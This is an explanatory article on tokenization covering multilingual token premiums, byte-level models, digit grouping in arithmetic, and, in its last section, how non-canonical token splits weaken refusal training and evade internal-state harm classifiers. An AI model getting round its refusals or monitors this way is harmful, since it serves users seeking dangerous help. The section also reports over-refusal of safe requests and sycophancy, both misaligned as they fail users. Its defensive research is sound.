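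Kim and Jung's encoding keeps UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes, which leaves English unchanged, and uses UTF-16 for the rest. UTF-16 stores code points up to 65,535 in two bytes and those above in four, so only characters that take three bytes in UTF-8 get shorter. The Hindi letter क, for instance, is 224, 164, 149 in UTF-8 but 21, 9 in the form of UTF-16 they use.

UTF-8 needs the third byte because 8 of its 24 bits mark where a character begins and how long it is. Kim and Jung's tokenizer has a separate set of 256 symbols for each encoding, so each symbol belongs to only one encoding. The second set uses up 256 vocabulary entries that could have gone to merges.

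With a 32,000-entry vocabulary, the average Santali sentence fell from 341 tokens to 223, while English stayed at about 31. Kim and Jung also tested a tokenizer that uses UTF-16 for everything. It had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three, at 0.160, compared with 0.198 for their method and 0.218 for ordinary BPE. But the coefficient improved partly because English rose from 31 tokens per sentence to 41, which does not help Santali speakers. Anyone comparing tokenizers should therefore look at token counts as well as ratios.

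The benefit shrinks as merges cover more of the text. Kim and Jung's method lowered the coefficient by 9.4% at 32,000 entries but by only 1.9% at 256,000. On samples that imitate the language mix of commercial tokenizers, the reduction was still 5.5% to 10% at 128,000 to 200,000 entries. At commercial sizes, the encoding mainly helps languages that the merges don't cover.

### Models that read bytes

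A byte-level model has no merges that could favour a language, but UTF-8 needs more bytes for some languages than for others. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues found in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) that translated sentences take about 2.0 times as many bytes in Russian as in English and 2.6 times as many in Hindi. With o200k, Hindi takes only about 1.6 times as many tokens as English, so switching to raw UTF-8 would make Hindi longer relative to English. Kim and Jung's encoding would help, because it shortens the input by 29% to 33% in all 39 test languages that mostly use three-byte characters.

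The usual way to make byte models affordable is to group bytes into patches. In Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, a small network reads the bytes, a large network runs once per patch, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. A patch ends where the next byte is hard to guess, as measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

where p(b) is the probability that b is the next byte. If the model is certain, H is 0. In the middle of a long word H is usually low, so the patch continues. At the start of a new word H tends to rise, and when it passes a set threshold, a new patch begins. H-Net, another design, has a small part of the model learn where to put the boundaries.

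Patches can vary in length without a fixed list of units, and a developer can choose an average length that suits each language. But *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) explains that long patches hurt quality because, while the model is writing the bytes of a patch, its large network's latest output covers only the patches before it. In the paper's tests, a model with 16-byte patches averaged 48.0% on eight English benchmarks, compared with 54.1% for a model that ran the large network on every byte.

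Zheng and colleagues address this by running the large network again inside a patch whenever the next byte is hard to predict. This raised the score to 54.2%, and the finished model still needed only about a third as much computation as the byte model. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) presents another way to save computation, in which a patch-based model predicts several bytes at once.

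Byte models have become competitive at moderate sizes. *Bolmo* reports that its models with one and seven billion parameters match or beat ordinary open models of the same size. The larger Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues converted to single bytes has no patches and took 6.5 times as long as the original to read a 64,000-byte prompt. It can also produce invalid text by choosing a wrong byte in the middle of a character.

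None of these papers names a leading commercial model that works on bytes throughout. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, comes closest to the ideas in this research. According to Kim and Jung, it uses UTF-16 bytes for text its vocabulary doesn't cover. OpenAI appears to have kept its o200k tokenizer through GPT-6.

### Whether a lower premium makes a model better

Comparisons of finished models give mixed results. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found that models tend to score higher in languages where the tokenizer keeps more words whole, but he warns that those languages also tend to have more training text. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, the model whose tokenizer split words least had the lowest score, but the tokenizers were all similar, at 2.72 to 3.00 tokens per word, and the models differed in many other ways.

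Limisiewicz and colleagues ran the largest controlled test. They trained 988 patch-based models and 320 models with ordinary tokens, varying the number of bytes per token or patch while holding the training computation fixed. Quality peaked at an intermediate length. They repeated the experiment with separate patch-based models for five other languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and gives the premium each language would have if it and English each used their best length.

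| Language | Bytes relative to English | Best bytes per patch | Premium at the best lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0 | 3.71 | 1.00 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 5.11 | 1.02 |
| French | 1.2 | 4.16 | 1.07 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 8.09 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 4.58 | 1.30 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 5.67 | 1.31 |

For Hindi, the calculation is 2.6 × 3.71 / 8.09 = 1.19. To check that the number of bytes causes the shift, Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a meaningless byte after every byte of English text. The best length nearly doubled, from 3.71 to 6.97. A model therefore works best when a patch holds roughly the same amount of meaning in every language, although exact equality isn't always ideal. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 put too few bytes into each token in Hindi and Vietnamese, so longer tokens should improve quality and lower the price in those languages.

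The improvement may be modest. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. They trained English models on single characters, which took about 4.5 times as many tokens as ordinary BPE. The character models were 11% worse after 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training and 6% worse after 20 times as many. Disabling 90% of the vocabulary raised the token count by 23%, but with the larger amount of training, predictions were very slightly better than with the full vocabulary. So an English text that takes a quarter more tokens takes more computation to process, but the model need not predict it any less well.

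In these experiments, models with shorter tokens trained on less text because their computation was fixed. Zheng and colleagues instead trained each model on the same 400 billion bytes of text. Across 200 languages, the byte model had the best average rank at predicting text, and the model with an ordinary tokenizer ranked poorly. Long sequences are evidently not harmful in themselves, since the byte model had the longest. But it used about four times as much computation per byte as the tokenizer model. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prediction, not question answering, and trained each design only once.

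#### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Foroutan and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models with ordinary BPE and with the variant that uses their rule for half of the merges. Across 22 languages, accuracy with the variant was higher in 14 and lower in 6, and the average gain was about 0.2 percentage points. Most of the differences are within the margin of error.

This result makes serious harm unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a benefit. In Bengali, both models scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. The ordinary tokenizer was also already fairly equal, so the new one had little to correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen to Amharic if its far higher premium fell to 1. It also didn't include the most equal version of the method.

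Kim and Jung's tokenizer made a much larger difference to token counts in languages such as Santali. But their matched models, most with 182 million parameters, showed only small and inconsistent changes in quality, and their benchmarks hardly cover the languages whose token counts fell most.

MoTo gives the most favourable result. Altıntaş and Raffel trained models with one billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and their MoTo model beat one with Llama's tokenizer in 18 of 21 languages. The gains were largest in languages such as Farsi, Turkish and Vietnamese, and performance in English did not drop even though English had only 8,000 vocabulary entries.

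But ordinary BPE tokenizers built for these 21 languages also beat Llama's in most of them. So part of the gain comes from building the tokenizer on text that resembles the training text, whether or not each language has its own tokenizer. Altıntaş and Raffel acknowledge that longer tokens may also have let the model train on more text within the same budget. That is an advantage for a developer, but it means that some of the improvement may come from the extra text rather than from better word pieces. They trained one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

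*Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the vocabulary from that of the amount of training text. It uses Belebele, a reading test available in many languages, to compare seven models that differ only in their tokenizers. The best new tokenizer divides vocabulary entries more evenly among languages and takes account of how words are built. The model using it scored 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than the one using ordinary BPE in three of four groups of languages. In the fourth group, the quarter of languages with the least training text, it scored 0.07 points lower.

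For a language with little training text, such as Santali, a fairer vocabulary can lower users' bills and leave more room in the context window, but it doesn't give the model more text to learn from. A developer who wants better answers in Santali will probably have to collect more Santali text as well.

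## Adding numbers that are cut into three-digit pieces

The effects of tokenization are easier to study in arithmetic than in language. Researchers can split the numbers in the same sum in different ways, and every answer is either right or wrong, whereas experiments on languages can rarely separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training text. In 2023, whether GPT-3.5 added two numbers correctly could depend on how the tokenizer split them. Leading models now reliably add hundred-digit numbers without a calculator, and the remaining errors mostly involve much longer numbers, smaller models, or answers written without intermediate steps.

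### Four ways to cut a number

Ordinary BPE treats digits like letters, so a number's pieces depend on which strings of digits were common in the tokenizer's training sample. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) shows that GPT-2 splits 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1. A model trained on such pieces can't learn one procedure for all four-digit numbers. Later developers therefore wrote pre-tokenization rules that split all numbers of the same length the same way.

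| Method | 12345 becomes | Model families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned pieces | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 45 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 12, 345 | Claude 3 (inferred), Arcee Trinity |

Splitting numbers into single digits requires only ten tokens in the vocabulary. Using groups of up to three digits requires 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, but a long number then takes about a third as many tokens to write. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, suspect that OpenAI chose three-digit groups for this reason.

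Anthropic has not published Claude's tokenizer, so the table's entry for Claude is based on a test that Buckley (2024) describes in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*. He asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and limited the number of tokens in its answer. It wrote "1" with a limit of two tokens and "1000" with a limit of three. One token apparently went to an invisible marker, which leaves two for the number, grouped from the right as 1|000 rather than from the left as 100|0.

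*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that the later Claude Opus 4.1 uses one token for every three digits, rounded up. Grouping from the left and grouping from the right both give that count, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its earlier direction. The paper also found that Gemini 2.5 uses one token per digit, whereas Buckley had listed Gemini 1.5 as using groups of three. Either Google changed its tokenizer or one of the two sources is mistaken.

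Arcee has published the rule for Trinity, its family of open models. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) cite Singh and Strouse as their reason for grouping digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1|234|567. This takes slightly more work than grouping from the left, because the program has to find the end of a number before it can make the first cut. The developers' initial version took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits, which they fixed by first cutting such strings into runs of at most 510 digits.

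### Where the pieces fail to line up

Cutting the numbers in 12345 + 98765 into three-digit pieces from the right gives 12|345 + 98|765. The last pieces give 345 + 765 = 1110, so 110 goes into the answer and 1 carries over. The first pieces give 12 + 98 + 1 = 111. The answer is 111|110, and each of its pieces comes from the pair of pieces in the same position, plus any carry.

When digits are grouped from the left, the sum is 123|45 + 987|65. The last pieces give 45 + 65 = 110, so 10 goes into the answer and 1 carries over. The first pieces give 123 + 987 + 1 = 1111, which is one digit too long for a token, so the tokenizer again splits the answer as 111|110. The fourth 1 comes from adding the first pieces but ends up in the second piece of the answer.

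The shift happens only when the answer is longer than both inputs. In 12345 + 11111 = 23456, grouping from the left gives 123|45 + 111|11 = 234|56, and the groups line up.

### The comma experiment

Users of OpenAI's service can send text but can't choose how it is split into tokens, so Singh and Strouse used commas to control the split. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so "8,302,080" has to split at the commas, while "8302080" becomes 830|208|0. They gave two models 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples.

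| Model, March 2023 version | Without commas | With commas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

These scores are too old to show how well current models add, but the experiment is still the best demonstration of how a split can cause errors. Singh and Strouse also tested two other possible reasons why commas helped. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash marks, as in "8#302#080", so the improvement probably didn't come from the model being used to seeing numbers with commas in ordinary text. Extra spaces around the plus sign did not bring the same improvement, and neither did separators that grouped the digits from the left, so it probably didn't come from the extra steps of computation that added tokens give the model either.

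They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set, with 100 sums for each of 13 combinations of input and answer lengths. Without commas, it got 844 of 900 right when the answer was as long as the longer input, but only 33 of 400 when the answer was longer than both inputs. In six of the nine combinations in the first group, the inputs had different lengths, so their pieces didn't line up with each other, but GPT-3.5 still got most of these sums right. It usually failed when the answer's pieces didn't line up with those of the inputs.

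In all but two of the 367 failures, the model got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. In one of the paper's examples, 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36, the first pieces give 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry makes it 1183. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the fourth digit, 3, falls in the next token. Singh and Strouse took the pattern as a sign that the model was following a systematic but flawed procedure, though they could not identify it. The number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy.

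With commas in the numbers, GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors in 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, the last digit of a token, which receives any carry from the next token, was off by one.

The model could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite the addition problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less.

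The effect weakened in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. In July 2024 Buckley repeated the test with 300 sums per model. Adding commas raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 94% to 98.3% and Llama 3 70B's from 68% to 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every sum right without commas. Buckley expected all developers to switch to grouping digits from the right, but GPT-5 still groups them from the left.

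Changing the tokenizer of a trained model can also improve its addition. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes how a few lines of code made Llama 3 8B's tokenizer group digits from the right, although the model had been trained with digits grouped from the left. The model's average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791 without retraining.

### Training models that differ in how they split numbers

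Tests on finished models can't show which split a developer should choose, because each model has adapted to the split it was trained on. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, therefore trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch with five tokenizers. The table gives accuracy for four of the tokenizers on problems in the four basic arithmetic operations, some with decimals.

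| Digits | Learned pieces | Three from the left | Three from the right | Single digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The comparison between the two groupings of three is the best controlled, since those models share a vocabulary and differ only in the direction in which they cut numbers. The advantage of single digits is much larger but harder to interpret. That model used DeepSeek's vocabulary, which differs from Llama 3's in other ways, and Hugging Face varied the number of layers to keep the models the same size. A model that writes one digit at a time also runs three times as many steps of computation per number. The gaps between the tokenizers were smaller on word problems.

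In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the split matters more in the answer than in the question, because training corrects a model one output token at a time. A model that writes 578 as one token chooses among 1,000 possibilities, and if it is wrong, the correction doesn't show which digit was wrong. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately makes three choices among ten and gets a correction for each.

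To test this, they trained small models on three-digit addition with every combination of whole or split inputs and whole or split answers. They wrote the numbers backwards so the model produced the last digit first, as people do when adding on paper. Models with split answers learned quickly and reliably, whether the inputs were whole or split, while models with whole answers learned less reliably.

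The final scores fit the theory less well. Among the five best models of each kind, those with split inputs and whole answers averaged 98.9%, about the same as the reverse arrangement at 98.6%. Only the models with whole numbers for both inputs and answers did clearly worse, at 85.3%. Better evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to read the digits of the answer from a model's internal state just before it began to write. They could reliably read all three digits when the model wrote whole numbers, but only the first digit to be written when it wrote single digits.

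Two models that split numbers differently have therefore been trained on different tasks, which makes them harder to compare. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different splits without mentioning the difference.

Longer pieces can also help. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares single digits with BitToken, a special encoding that gives every number one token. In one set of runs, BitToken did better than single digits on multiplication (0.93 against 0.63) but worse on averaging a list (0.49 against 0.82). *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a 2026 conference paper, tests controlled digit splits, special number encodings and models that read bytes. None of them beat ordinary BPE once the comparison also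 counted general language ability. No split is therefore best for everything, although grouping from the right seems to be an easy improvement for developers who already use groups of three.

### How a model adds

Just as a model has to learn how its tokens are spelled, it has to learn that the token for 345 ends in 5.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the embeddings of the 819 numbers below 1,000 that have their own token in GPT-2. From a number's embedding, a simple classifier could identify the last digit almost perfectly, but it could predict the remainder after division by 3 no better than chance.

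Several studies have found that models place numbers around circles. On a circle with ten positions, a number's position gives its last digit, and adding means moving around the circle. Starting at 6 and moving 8 steps leads to 4, the last digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix and appear to add by such rotations. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *a geometric calculator*, shows a model doing this on circles of 2, 5 and 10 positions in parallel. The researchers also changed the positions to test whether the circles cause the answer.

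Circles give only remainders, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the sum. *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, by ByteByteGo, summarises Anthropic's study of how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network places the answer between 88 and 97, and another computes the last digit, 5, which leaves 95 as the only possible answer.

Whether circles form depends on the tokenizer. *Convergent Evolution* describes models trained on six-digit addition. With three-digit tokens, the model learned the pattern of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. It learned none of this pattern when most six-digit numbers had their own token, probably because there were so many tokens that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn how it related to the others.

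The direction of the cut also affects components added to a model. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, added a small calculator to the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The calculator had to extract digits from the model's internal state, and it had serious trouble when the researchers numbered the digits from the right, as place value suggests. Numbering them from the left, to match the tokenizer, fixed this, and the model then got 98% to 99% of a standard set of arithmetic problems right.

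### Counting letters

Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" became a popular demonstration that models miss the characters inside their tokens. If a tokenizer cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three ID numbers and must have learned that the pieces contain one, zero and two r's. Spelling is harder to learn than the digits of number tokens, because there are only 1,110 number tokens and they follow a regular system, while a vocabulary has tens of thousands of word pieces that follow no such system.

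Writing a word out letter by letter makes the units visible, just as rewriting a sum with commas does. Since reading single bytes gave Qwen3.8-27B little advantage once it could reason first, models now miscount letters mainly when they answer without reasoning or when the string is rare and they never learned its spelling.

### Long arithmetic in late 2026

By early 2026, models had won medals in international mathematics competitions and proved new lemmas for researchers, but they still made mistakes in plain addition. Bie and colleagues at Google tested six models, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write only the answer. All six became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

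Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number relative to the other before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Tokens seem to affect the misalignments. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often slipped by three digits, while the Gemini models, which use single-digit tokens, slipped by one, so the slip was one full token in each case. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which left no shorter piece at the end. But the models with single-digit tokens had more misalignments overall. Hugging Face's results favour single-digit tokens for numbers of up to five digits, but with an 80-digit number a model has many more tokens to keep in order.

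Close carry errors look more like random slips. If a model makes one with probability p at each risky column, it gets through n such columns with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is risky, so a sum of 75-digit numbers has about 15 risky columns. If p is 1%, the model gets all of them right 86% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often matched where the first error occurred, though several models were less likely to make an error at the last risky column.

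Current models do much better when they can reason. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems on 31 October 2026, 20 for each length, without a calculator. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. The table shows how many of the longest problems seven of the models solved.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
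| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 121 |

The first three models made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits or on any product. Some of the improvement since February comes from the prompt, which no longer told the models to write only the answer. Their remaining errors are too few to show whether tokens still contribute to them. Two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors occurred at 300 digits, a multiple of three.

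Most of the open models' failures were answers that ran out of tokens, which a user would notice. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 looked finished and differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

Mohsenvand also built a system that makes no such errors, because ordinary software, not the model, aligns the digits. The software lays the sum out on a grid and shows a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, an image of one column at a time, containing a carry, a top digit and a bottom digit. The carry can be blank or 1, and each digit can be blank or 0 to 9, so addition has only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. The model, which Mohsenvand trained on these views, returns the column's sum, and the software moves to the next column. A computer-checked proof shows that if the model is right on every view and the software works correctly, the system is right on sums of any length.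 Multiplication, division and other procedures bring the total to 2,446 views, and the model answered all of them correctly. The system solved all 220 problems, while the same model without it solved at most 23.

A calculator is simpler and just as exact, and most leading models can call one. The main risk is then that the model doesn't use the tool or miscopies its result. Gemini 2.5 Pro got some of Bie and colleagues' sums wrong in these ways even when it could run code.

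Sums of 300 digits rarely come up outside cryptography, where a 2,048-bit key has up to 617 digits and dedicated software does the arithmetic. Errors are a more realistic risk in a long series of ordinary sums, such as a set of accounts that a model totals in its own text. Flawless results on 180 shorter problems don't rule out a small error rate. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would get all 180 right about one time in six, and it would make about ten errors in a ledger of 1,000 entries.

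Small models that answer immediately to save time or money are more likely to get sums wrong. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-0.8B got none of 20 ten-digit sums right. A developer who uses such a model for invoices or doses should have code do the arithmetic and insert the result directly.

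## Why safety training can depend on how a text is split

Adding commas to a sum changed GPT-3.5's answers because it changed how the text was split into tokens, and the split can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Late in training, developers teach models to refuse such requests using examples of requests and suitable answers. The tokenizer always turns a given text into the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Refusal training therefore uses almost entirely canonical sequences, although the model partly understands many other sequences that decode to the same words.

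### Understanding without refusal

Gastaldi and colleagues call the existence of these extra sequences spurious ambiguity. In their smallest example, the vocabulary contains only "t", "h", "e", "th" and "he", so three sequences decode to "the". If th·e is the canonical one, a model still gives all three some probability, so its probability for the text is the sum

P(the) = Q(th·e) + Q(t·he) + Q(t·h·e)

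where Q is its probability for a token sequence. The ambiguity is spurious because it comes from the model and not from the language. The unspaced string "anicecream" is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, since it could be "an ice cream" or "a nice cream".

A perfect model of canonical text would give the other two sequences a probability of zero. For a prompt with a non-canonical split S, the probability of an answer A would then be

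Q(A | S) = Q(S, A) / Q(S) = 0 / 0

so the training text doesn't define what should follow. A real model still computes an answer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it matches the answer to the canonical version.

Developers can't check every case either, because even a short text can be split in too many ways. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) notes that summing exactly over so many splits is computationally intractable, so researchers have to approximate the sum.

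Chat models still perform fairly well when text is split in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues found that random splits lowered the performance of three models by between 7% and 27%. When the questions were split into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. All three models held up better on the nine benchmarks that asked for a written answer than on the eleven multiple-choice tests, perhaps because a model that writes at length soon has its own normally split words to build on.

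The models seem to treat an odd split as a misspelling. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat over 90% of oddly split words correctly. But when given a misspelled word and an oddly split one, it identified the misspelled word 56% of the time, close to chance. The version without instruction training did about as well on both tests, but it imitated the supposed errors when it continued a text. Further experiments traced this difference to instruction training, which teaches a model to treat the user's message and its own reply as separate turns. The model then writes fluently however strange the message looks.

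These tests measured task performance, not refusals. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) confirms that alternative splits can weaken a model's refusals even when the model still understands the request.

### Accepting text instead of token numbers

A service can prevent this by accepting only text and splitting it with its own tokenizer, so that every request is canonical. If the service must accept token numbers from other software, it can decode them and encode the resulting text again, which takes very little computation compared with running the model.

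The drawback is that users lose some useful splits. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at describing what code does from 68.6% to 82.9% by feeding it single characters. Grouping digits from the right raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Service operators could still apply such splits for particular tasks.

A text-only interface doesn't protect open models, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can give it any token sequence. Its protection also depends on the model still using the tokenizer from its safety training. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) notes that developers sometimes prune or replace a vocabulary after training. GlitchPatch, the repair for glitch tokens, also by design gives the model sequences that the original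 tokenizer would not produce. A developer who makes such a change should repeat the refusal tests as well as the accuracy tests.

The interface also has to keep control tokens (the special tokens that mark messages) out of user input by encoding typed copies of them as ordinary characters. This adds a few tokens when people write about chat formats. A service that accepts token numbers should reject the reserved numbers before decoding, because some special tokens disappear when decoded. Neither measure stops misleading instructions in ordinary words, such as those on a web page that the model reads. Alqahtani and colleagues want developers to include the tokenizer in security tests and audit each version of it, partly because under-trained tokens can make output unpredictable even without an attacker.

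### Training on varied splits

Developers of open models need a defence inside the model. Wolf and colleagues make two copies of the model and train one to behave like the other, which stays fixed. The fixed copy receives each prompt in its canonical form, while the trained copy receives the same prompt in eight random splits. The method needs no human-written refusals because the target is the model's own normal behaviour.

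They also prove that developers should vary the split of the prompt but not of the answer. Suppose a coin flip decides between two ways of splitting an answer. Even a perfect model can't predict the flip, so its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is at least one bit higher. In general,

lowest possible loss = H(answer) + H(split | answer)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Varying only the prompt adds no such term, because the way a question is split carries no information about its answer. The experiments agree. A model trained on heavily split prompts and answers produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 42%, compared with less than 0.1% when only the prompts varied.

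The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B on 200 harmful requests and 250 safe ones. The harmful requests were not in the training data, and their splits were chosen to weaken refusals.

| Further training | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Varied prompts, ready-made answers | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Varied prompts, matching the fixed copy | 2.0% | 6.8% |

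Both methods with varied prompts protect the model, but training on ready-made answers also makes it refuse many more safe requests. The training data must include harmful prompts, because a model trained only on harmless ones still answered 31.5% of the harmful requests. Mild variation in the splits was not enough either. With splits that added 28% more tokens on average, the model still answered 16.5% of the harmful requests, whereas the splits used for the table's last row made prompts 3.6 times as long. The training also made the model more likely to refuse misspelled harmful requests, which pass unchanged through a text-only interface.

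The main drawback is some loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. The method in the last row also made two of the three models tested more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the prompt. Another version, which matches the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, reduced both weaknesses in all three models but caused the largest loss of accuracy in the two smaller ones. The largest of the three has only seven billion parameters. No such training is permanent in an open model, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

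It is also unclear how well the protection carries over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi note that earlier work on alternative splits and refusals covered only English. Their own study used ordinary tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance tended to fall more in languages with more tokens per word. The losses largely remained when the new split had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input can't fully explain them.

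They then trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English exam questions, each in 30 versions with varied splits. Its average accuracy on random splits across the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But training on 30 copies of each question in canonical form raised it to 73.7%, so varying the splits added only about one point. The relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after, so the model got better at the questions without becoming less sensitive to the split. Wolf and colleagues' method penalises differences between splits directly, which may be why it worked better.

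### Showing a classifier what the model reads

Many services also run a separate classifier to detect harmful requests. It should receive exactly the same text as the model. Some tokenizers first convert text to lower case or strip accents, so a classifier that uses one can't distinguish some words that are different in the model's input. In Yoruba, where accents mark tone, removing them could change the meaning of a sentence.

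The safest arrangement is to decode the tokens the model received, showing any control tokens as visible labels, and give the decoded text to the classifier. All splits of a text decode to the same string, so the classifier's output doesn't depend on the split. The classifier is a second model that has to run on every request and work in the request's language.

A classifier can use less compute by reading the main model's internal state. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) describes one that also strengthens or removes the internal signal for harm, and it added only 0.7% to 2.2% to response times. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

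Such a classifier can also fail on the same splits as the model. Wolf and colleagues trained one to recognise harmful prompts from OLMo-2-7B's internal state. It detected all of them in canonical form but only 32% under splits that weaken refusals. The accuracy of a second classifier, which sorted the same prompts by topic, fell only from 76% to 59%. The internal state kept much of the information about the topic but lost most of the signal that normally leads to refusal. After the training on varied splits shown in the table's last row, the first classifier detected 92%. Developers who rely on internal signals should therefore combine them with that training or with a separate check of the text.

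### Weaker refusals in languages with little data

Models also refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little text online, even when the tokenization is canonical. Aziz and colleagues tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in the six with the least. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages.

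One possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits these languages into many small pieces and might weaken the link to refusals learned in English. Another is a shortage of safety examples in these languages. The two causes are hard to separate because a language that is rare online is usually rare in both the text used to train the tokenizer and the safety data.

Some papers attribute safety failures partly to the tokenizer. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, names tokenization as part of the explanation. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily six models agree with a user's harmful or biased opinion in 38 languages. It calls a high number of tokens per word a "structural driver" of the problem, but its evidence is a correlation, and it also calls training data coverage the "operative variable". Two of the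 models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, did about as well in many smaller languages as in large ones, but much worse in languages outside their training. Sarvam-M has both a specialised tokenizer and specialised training data, so its results can't show which one helped.

*IndicSafe* (2026), by contrast, argues that script coverage did not cause the safety differences it found, because two tokenizers had no unknown characters in any of its 12 languages. But a tokenizer can cover every character and still cut words into tiny pieces, so the way text is split could still contribute to those differences.

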